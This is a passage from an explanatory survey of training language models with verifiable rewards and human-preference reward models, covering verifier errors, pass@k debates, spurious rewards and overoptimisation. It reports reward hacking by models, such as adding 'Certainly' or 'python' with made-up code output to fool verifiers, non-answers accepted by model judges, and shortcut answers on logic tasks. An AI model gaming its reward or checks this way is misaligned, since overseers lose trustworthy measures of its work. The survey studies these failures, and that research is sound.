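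This follows from exact match. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning, y for the model's answer and y* for the reference answer. Under exact match, the average reward after reasoning z is

sum over all y of π(y|x,z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y*|x,z)

Suppose that, after some line of reasoning, the model has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer. Exact match would give that reasoning a reward of 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives it a reward of 0.3 every time, which is the same on average but less noisy.

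Training makes reasoning with an above-average reward more probable. It also makes the reference answer more probable, even if the model has never written it. This partly avoids the limit Davis and Recht described, that training can only reinforce answers the model already gives. But the increase is proportional to the answer's current probability, so it is almost zero for a fact the model doesn't know.

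Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with VeriFree and, for comparison, with a language model as verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier. For a smaller model, the two methods scored almost the same. The runs with the verifier also penalised bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the verifier wasn't the only difference between the methods.

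Like exact match, VeriFree can give a model a low reward for wording a correct answer differently from the reference. If a model would write "sodium chloride" 90% of the time and "NaCl" 5% of the time, and the reference answer is "NaCl", the reward is 0.05. Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by training on answers of fewer than seven tokens. In a mathematics experiment, adding equivalent answers to the references improved results slightly.

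### How random errors slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r, regardless of what the answer contains. A right answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

With 5% false acceptances and 15% false rejections, the gap is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, where a perfect verifier would give 1.

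If a fraction p of the answers to a question is right, the average reward is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. Subtracting it gives these average advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

right answer: (1 − p)(1 − a − r)

wrong answer: −p(1 − a − r)

Both are the error-free values multiplied by 0.80. When two of eight answers are right, the values shrink from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.60 and −0.20. The update still points in the same direction on average, so the model learns the same thing more slowly. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), this holds as long as 1 − a − r is above zero. At zero the verdicts carry no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers.

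On hard questions, a larger share of rewards goes to wrong answers than the average suggests. If only 1% of a model's answers are right, a verifier that accepts 85% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones will correctly accept 0.85% of all answers and wrongly accept 4.95%, so about 85% of the rewarded answers are wrong. A right answer is still far more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, but a small sample may contain no right answers.

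Experiments mostly support the formula. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a model's best average test score on programming tasks when it was trained with random errors in its rewards. The score was 0.900 with 5% false acceptances and 15% false rejections, 0.892 with 5% of each, and 0.851 with 40% of each. Each result comes from essentially one training run, so the small difference between the first two means little.

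Reward errors harm some models much more than others. Gupta and Joshi cite results by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were inverted.

### Errors that a model can exploit

In practice, verifiers tend to make the same mistake on replies that share a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature. If a verifier accepts every reply that contains a certain word, a wrong answer with that word gets the same reward as a right one. Training then doesn't favor the right answer, and adding a word is usually easier than solving the problem.

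Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how verifier errors affect training, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to a perfect verifier and trained two small models with each version.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
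| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

The two words had such different effects because of what models learned to write along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of otherwise mostly correct reasoning. Those rewarded for "python" wrote computer code and then made up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy, since even a rare false acceptance can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

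A verifier for factual questions that accepts any reply containing the reference answer could likewise teach the model to list every plausible name. Systematic false rejections are usually less harmful, because the model can learn to avoid them. For example, when Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected correct answers written in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. But if the reward also ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer, false rejections make answering seem riskier than it is, and training can collapse, as it did when the TruthRL method used a rule-based verifier.

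Language models are especially easy to exploit when they serve as verifiers. Some have accepted replies that contain no answer, and in several experiments the model in training began to produce such replies instead of answering the questions. Improving a verifier's results on a fixed test doesn't guarantee protection. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, which raised the trained model's average accuracy on mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. After they fine-tuned the small model, it judged a fixed set of answers more accurately. But the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that the fine-tuned verifier accepted, and its best average accuracy was only 55.6%.

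Developers can make a verifier more robust by fine-tuning it on non-answers and cut-off replies labelled as wrong. They can also choose a model that outputs only a verdict, since Huang and colleagues found such models harder to fool than those that write out their reasoning first. Comparing the reward with an independent judge's scores during training helps reveal when the system being trained is exploiting the verifier.

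None of these measures is complete. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which fine-tuning a verifier on inputs known to fool it cut the average number of false acceptances in training from 655 to 42. A new search still found inputs that hardened verifiers wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

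## What does a model learn from being rewarded for correct answers?

Correctness rewards have brought large gains in mathematics and in answering questions with a search engine. Researchers disagree about whether models gain new abilities or only become more consistent at giving good answers they already gave occasionally. Some reported gains come from memorised test questions, or from a change in where the model writes its answer.

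### Reasoning without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with no human demonstrations, human preferences or learned reward model. To reward correct answers, a program compared final answers in mathematics with reference answers and ran the model's code on test cases. Replies received a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between set markers. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

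*DeepSeek-R1* describes training a model for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million answers in all. This training raised its score on the 2024 AIME competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, the score reached 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors.

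The replies also changed in ways that no one had demonstrated. They grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, and more often included checks and alternative approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became more common. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, because the reward did not depend on readability. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

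### Learning to search

A correctness reward can also train a model to use a search engine. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model alternates between reasoning and searching, and the reward depends only on its final answer. The model writes its search queries as part of its reply, so the policy gradient raises the probability of queries that lead to right answers, even though nobody labels the queries as good or bad.

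Two models trained this way scored an average of 41% and 20% higher than systems that retrieve documents but lack this training. These gains are relative, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 30% to about 42%. The comparison systems had the same underlying models, training data and retrieval method, so better documents in the collection can't explain the difference.

*ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar system that searches Wikipedia and is rewarded for word overlap with the reference answer and for correct formatting. But rewarding the final answer may not be the best way to teach searching. *R-Search* (2025) reports that a model trained with several rewards for search and reasoning did better than Search-R1 in most comparisons, with a margin of 5.6% on MuSiQue, a difficult set of questions that require several facts.

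### More frequent answers or new abilities?

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, describes RLVR as turning behaviours that occasionally work in the starting model into robust ones. The dispute is over whether it does more than that, and most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then

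pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, a model usually fails on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. So pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of which questions it can answer at all. Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this invented example with two questions:

| | Success rate on question A | Success rate on question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
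|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that trained models did better on one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training questions solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

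A trained model could solve almost no AIME problems that its starting model could not. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made existing reasoning more frequent without adding fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its starting model at every k. This fits the limit Davis and Recht described, since those solutions came from outside the model.

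One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that this training helps at every number of attempts (k). The hand check covered too few problems to rule out that benefit.

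Other researchers report abilities that the starting model seemed to lack. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes problems that a model failed 256 times before training but could solve during training. Those failures don't prove that the model was unable to solve the problems before training, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

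*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds complex skills by improving the simple steps they consist of. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 35% of the time. This makes the model much more useful, though whether the improvement counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

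Results may also differ on tasks that require tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained agent did slightly worse than its starting model on one category of tasks with one attempt per task (33.5% against 36.3%), but better with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern.

### The dispute in 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the starting models' lead at large k was more than statistical noise. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with the usual limits on reply length. Only one met the criterion for a real crossover, and only narrowly. But some of the tests were too small to be conclusive. For one model, Yang calculated that the test would detect a real loss of the estimated size only 21% of the time.

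The limit on reply length also affects whether a crossover appears. Starting models tend to write longer replies, so a tight limit cuts off more of their replies before they reach an answer. For the model DeepScaleR-1.5B, Yang found no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens and a clear one with 32,000.

With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. One of them, ProRL, had been trained for an unusually long time. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL's developers had argued that such training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting model. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss in up to 128 attempts.

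Yang traced the losses in the small models to a few problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue.

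So RLVR seems to improve most of what a model can already do, but also to make it stop finding a few solutions. How far it can go beyond the starting model probably depends on the training questions. GRPO has nothing to reinforce on a problem that the model never solves, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need outside structure, such as a curriculum, before rewards can help.

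These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the limits of AI in general. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so training doesn't confine a model to solutions that people have already written down. But these results don't show that RLVR supplied that ability, because the systems also benefit from larger starting models, more computation and many attempts that a proof checker can test.

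### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, it might work even with bad rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Before this training, the model correctly answered 49.4% of the questions in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
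| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The model had a useful habit that training could strengthen. In 65% of its replies, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it could not run the code. About 61% of these replies were correct, compared with at most 35% of the others. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of replies with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama models, which lacked the habit. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers rarely helped those models.

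Rewards decided by a coin toss can strengthen a model's habits even though the advantages under GRPO then average zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how much training on one batch can change a token's probability, typically to about 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does often. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others by chance.

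Memorisation may explain part of the gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems on a newer test. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse.

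Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with rewards assigned by coin toss on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem the model could have memorised. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Apparently the instruction alone made the model produce useful behaviour, and training then strengthened some of it.

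Researchers should therefore test rewards on several families of models. Xiong and colleagues' comparison of GRPO and rejection sampling, for example, also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and some of its large improvements may reflect abilities that almost any training would have brought out.

### Better answers or better formatting?

Models trained on mathematics often improve on tests in other subjects too, but Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found that much of this improvement was a change in formatting rather than general learning. Asked for a runner's average speed, one model ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before training and put the letter B in a box afterward. Both answers were right, but a grading program that reads only the box gave credit only for the second.

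Lyu regraded the replies of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models with a program that could find the answer in either place. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, which means formatting accounted for 82% of it. The estimate was 77% when language models graded the replies instead. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Formatting also did not explain the gains on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models in each pair already boxed their answers.

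The effect could also matter for training on general questions. Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.2% to 63.0% by training it with a language model as verifier. Lyu didn't test this model, so nobody knows how much of that gain would remain if a second program graded the answers.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Rewarding correct final answers rewards lucky guesses as well as sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its replies to a four-option question and is right in 95% of those. In the other 80% it guesses, and is right 25% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 19% + 20% = 39%, so about half of the rewarded replies are guesses.

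Training still favours sound reasoning on average. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.95 − 0.39 = +0.56 for a reply with sound reasoning and 0.25 − 0.39 = −0.14 for a guess. This helps explain how a reward that ignores the reasoning can improve it. But the reward does so only as long as sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than the alternative.

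If a shortcut always produces an accepted answer, the reward does not favor proper reasoning over the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which models had to find a rule that sorted examples into categories. The verifier checked only whether the categories were right, so models trained with RLVR learned to list each example's category without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

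Some methods can teach a model to contradict its own reasoning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model reasons that there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. A method that always makes the reference answer more probable would train the model to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree largely avoids this by giving little weight to reasoning that makes the reference answer improbable.

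### Rewarding each step

One remedy is to judge the steps as well as the answer. In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on final answers alone with feedback on steps, using school mathematics problems. Both produced about the same number of right answers, and feedback on final answers needed fewer labels. But to get sound reasoning, the researchers needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, down from 14.0% for the previous best.

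In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used a harder set of problems. They trained one reward model on people's judgements of individual steps and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The step-trained model chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the answer-trained model. The test only covered choosing between finished solutions, and training a model on such scores has proved harder.

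*DeepSeekMath* reported better results from scoring the steps of a solution, but a year later DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a learned reward model for either steps or answers. It had found that such models were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have required a lot of computation.

Later experiments support that caution. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which rewording a model's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a step-scoring reward model. The reward model had apparently given more weight to writing style than to valid logic. In another experiment, by Agrawal and colleagues, training on such a model's scores reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. Human labels aren't fully reliable either. About 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' published collection are wrong.

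A reward model that scores individual solution steps becomes less accurate as training changes the solutions it scores, so developers may need to keep updating it. Most open reasoning models are still trained using checks of the final result, although these checks can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

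## How are human preferences turned into a reward?

Checking the final result works only if a program can recognise a correct one. For other questions, developers can use RLHF. They collect preference comparisons, fit a reward model to them and train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to the RLHF Book, the reward model and the policy usually start from the same fine-tuned model, but the reward model is changed to output a number instead of text.

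### Why people compare answers

Annotators could instead rate each answer from 1 to 10. But one person's 7 may be another's 5, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. A strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that relative judgements are often easier to get than consistent scores, from both people and AI judges.

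Annotators still disagree about many comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between people who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, particularly when the two texts were alike. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and about 95% of the pairs they had discussed.

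Disagreement among annotators limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If 83% of annotators prefer one answer and 17% prefer the other in every pair, two annotators picked at random agree 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72% of the time. Even a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single annotator's choice only 83% of the time.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies DPO. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

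probability that people prefer A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). For a gap of 1, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share who prefer A | Loss if the annotator prefers A | Loss if the annotator prefers B |
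|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A gap of 1 between their rewards, with A higher, gives an average loss of 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.58, which is about as low as the loss can go. A gap of 4 gives 1.10, because it greatly increases the loss for the 27 annotators who chose B.

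The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may have little to do with how much better it is. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. If most annotators miss a subtle factual error, the spelling mistake will lower the score more than the factual error does.

### A score with no zero

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of its predictions. Annotators compare answers to the same question, so adding a different constant to each question's scores would fit the comparisons equally well. For example, a reward model might give "Wout Weghorst" a score of 2 and "Virgil van Dijk" a score of 1. On another question, it might give two false answers scores of 6 and 5. Both pairs of scores predict a 73% preference for the first answer, and the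 comparisons don't show that both answers to the second question are false.

Developers can set the constant by convention. Pukdee and colleagues require the scores to average zero over a chosen set of answers. A score of zero then means the answer is average for that set, whereas a correctness reward of zero means the verifier rejected the answer.

This matters when the policy gets every answer to a question wrong. With a correctness reward, GRPO then leaves the policy unchanged. A reward model will usually give the answers different scores, so GRPO makes the wrong answers with the highest scores more likely.

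### Question answering with cited evidence

Annotators who don't know the answer to a question can hardly judge whether a reply is true. Nakano and colleagues therefore had WebGPT quote web pages as references. They reasoned that annotators would find it easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and would agree with each other more often.

The reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons and tested on 5,500 others. Each doubling of the training comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Annotators compared answers from a policy trained against the reward model with answers from one trained only to imitate people, and preferred the former 58% of the time. When the imitating policy wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, annotators preferred that answer to a single attempt by the same policy 68% of the time. Using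 the reward model for both training and selection added little, perhaps because both methods exploited the same errors in it.

When answers include references, a model can also earn reward by picking sources that annotators find convincing, whether or not those sources represent the evidence fairly. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

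*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. GopherCite looks up the question on Google and backs its answer with an exact quotation. Annotators judged whether each of two answers was plausible (a sensible reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them it was true), then chose between them. The researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict both the choices and whether an answer was plausible and supported.

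On a set of 115 factual questions, 50% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported after supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning raised this to 61%. When the supervised fine-tuned model instead wrote 64 answers and the one with the highest score was returned, the figure was 80%, close to the 84% for answers and evidence collected from people.

GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a fixed threshold. When it declined 30% of the factual questions, more than 90% of its remaining answers were plausible and supported. It is surprising that a single threshold worked for all questions if scores for different questions aren't comparable. It may have worked because the reward model also learned from judgements of single answers, which distinguish good answers from bad ones.

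But GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. A quotation can support a false answer, for instance if it comes from a page about a fictional world.

OpenAI applied the same three steps to a much wider range of requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank models' answers. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Only about 15% of the prompts from users were question-answering requests. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

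InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks that called for using only the supplied text (21% of the time, compared with 41%). But it still invented facts, hedged at length on simple questions and failed to notice false premises. Training also lowered its scores on some reading-comprehension tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses, but did not eliminate them, by mixing in more of the original training on ordinary text.

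### How well reward models recognise correct answers

Researchers test a reward model by having it score answers of known quality. In *RewardBench* (2024), a model passes an item if it scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test in which most items have one good answer and three bad ones, and guessing gives 25%. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, picked the right answer for 84.6% of factual questions and 77.6% of mathematics questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, was better at mathematics (89.8%) but worse on facts (75.5%).

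Predicting preferences and recognising correct answers seem to be partly separate skills. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models that write an assessment before choosing between two answers. In some assessments, the model considered many criteria, such as clarity and tone. In others, it first solved the problem, then judged the answers against its solution.

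| How the reward model learned to assess answers | Accuracy on preferences | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Many criteria | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Solve the problem first | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Both, depending on the task | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Solving the problem first raised scores by six points on correctness but did not raise them on preferences. Larger general-purpose models are better judges overall. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 87.2% across all five test collections, compared with 79.4% for the best of these small models.

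Zhang and colleagues used RLVR for the last stage of training, rewarding the model when its choice matched the stored label. A reward model trained this way can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, just as a policy can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe reward models that learn to choose by length or formatting and then write plausible criteria to justify the choice. They reduced the problem by rewarding the model only if its verdict was right, and rewarding it more the better its stated reasons matched checked evidence. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.1% on RewardBench but 76.1% on RM-Bench, a test designed to detect reward models that are swayed by style.

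Reward models can score answers to simple factual questions well. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes one that scored five replies to "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" got the highest score, and adding the false detail that Rome is known as "The City of Love" lowered the score.

Pukdee and colleagues had a model write several answers to each problem in GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, and scored them with a reward model. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped substantially, and some right answers scored below wrong answers to the same problem. The researchers then kept only pairs in which the right answer scored at least 2 points higher. Across all the remaining pairs, the scores of right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily, so no single cutoff could separate them. This overlap would be expected if the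 scores include a different added constant for each question.

Some apparent errors by reward models are mistakes in the tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports an RM-Bench item that asks why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The better answer is labelled as a general statement about school safety, so a reward model is marked wrong if it prefers the reply that points out that the question makes no sense.

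A reward model with a higher test score doesn't always train a better policy. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's average score correlated strongly (0.87) with how well it picked the best of 16 answers. But when they trained policies with PPO, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some high-scoring models gave much worse results because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts.

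### When a higher score means a worse answer

Tests of a reward model use fixed sets of answers, but training pushes the system towards answers with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Measuring overoptimization with people would take a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then used the smaller models to train a policy with PPO or to pick the best of n answers. As optimization against a smaller model increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while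 the smaller model's score continued to rise.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed these formulas, in which α and β depend on the reward model:

best of n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The divergence from picking the best of n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.74 for the best of 6 answers, peaks at 1 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.75 for the best of about 22,000.

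Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If answer quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Such error shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Quality falls only if the reward model makes worse errors on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the policy keeps making its answers longer, past the point where more detail helps.

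Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, while training on the same ones four times did not. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

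They saw similar curves with WebGPT. But their experiment couldn't show what happens when annotators are wrong, because they defined the gold model's scores as correct.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

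Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much training a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(K, log M))

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. The log M comes from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

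They tested this on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The formula fitted the best gains closely, even when random noise reversed about a third of the choices. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well. The tests covered picking the best of many answers and reweighting a fixed set of them, but not training a policy.

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only about 40%. The theory also suggests raising the KL limit, K, in step with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons would justify raising K by 0.7.

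## Does training on human approval make answers more correct or only more convincing?

A reward model learns to predict which answers people choose, including the choices people get wrong. Training against such a model may raise approval without raising correctness. Whether correctness improves depends on how much people value accuracy when they choose and how often they can tell that an answer is wrong.

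### What goes into an overall rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text also lowered it, but by much less.

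The workers also found it hard to judge factual accuracy separately from a reply's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers included some replies that a model had written to a different request. Being off topic doesn't make a reply less true, yet the workers marked these replies as less factual. Their low opinion of the whole reply probably affected each separate judgement.

In another experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. Workers checked 1,500 of these texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and this gap was largest for assertive texts and smallest for cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious texts had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed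 less, but the workers thought they had more.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. A confident tone may raise quality ratings, or better answers may tend to sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They consider this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, because the two models differ in many other ways.

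Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal much about what they value. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it stated that Lucifer is a planet.

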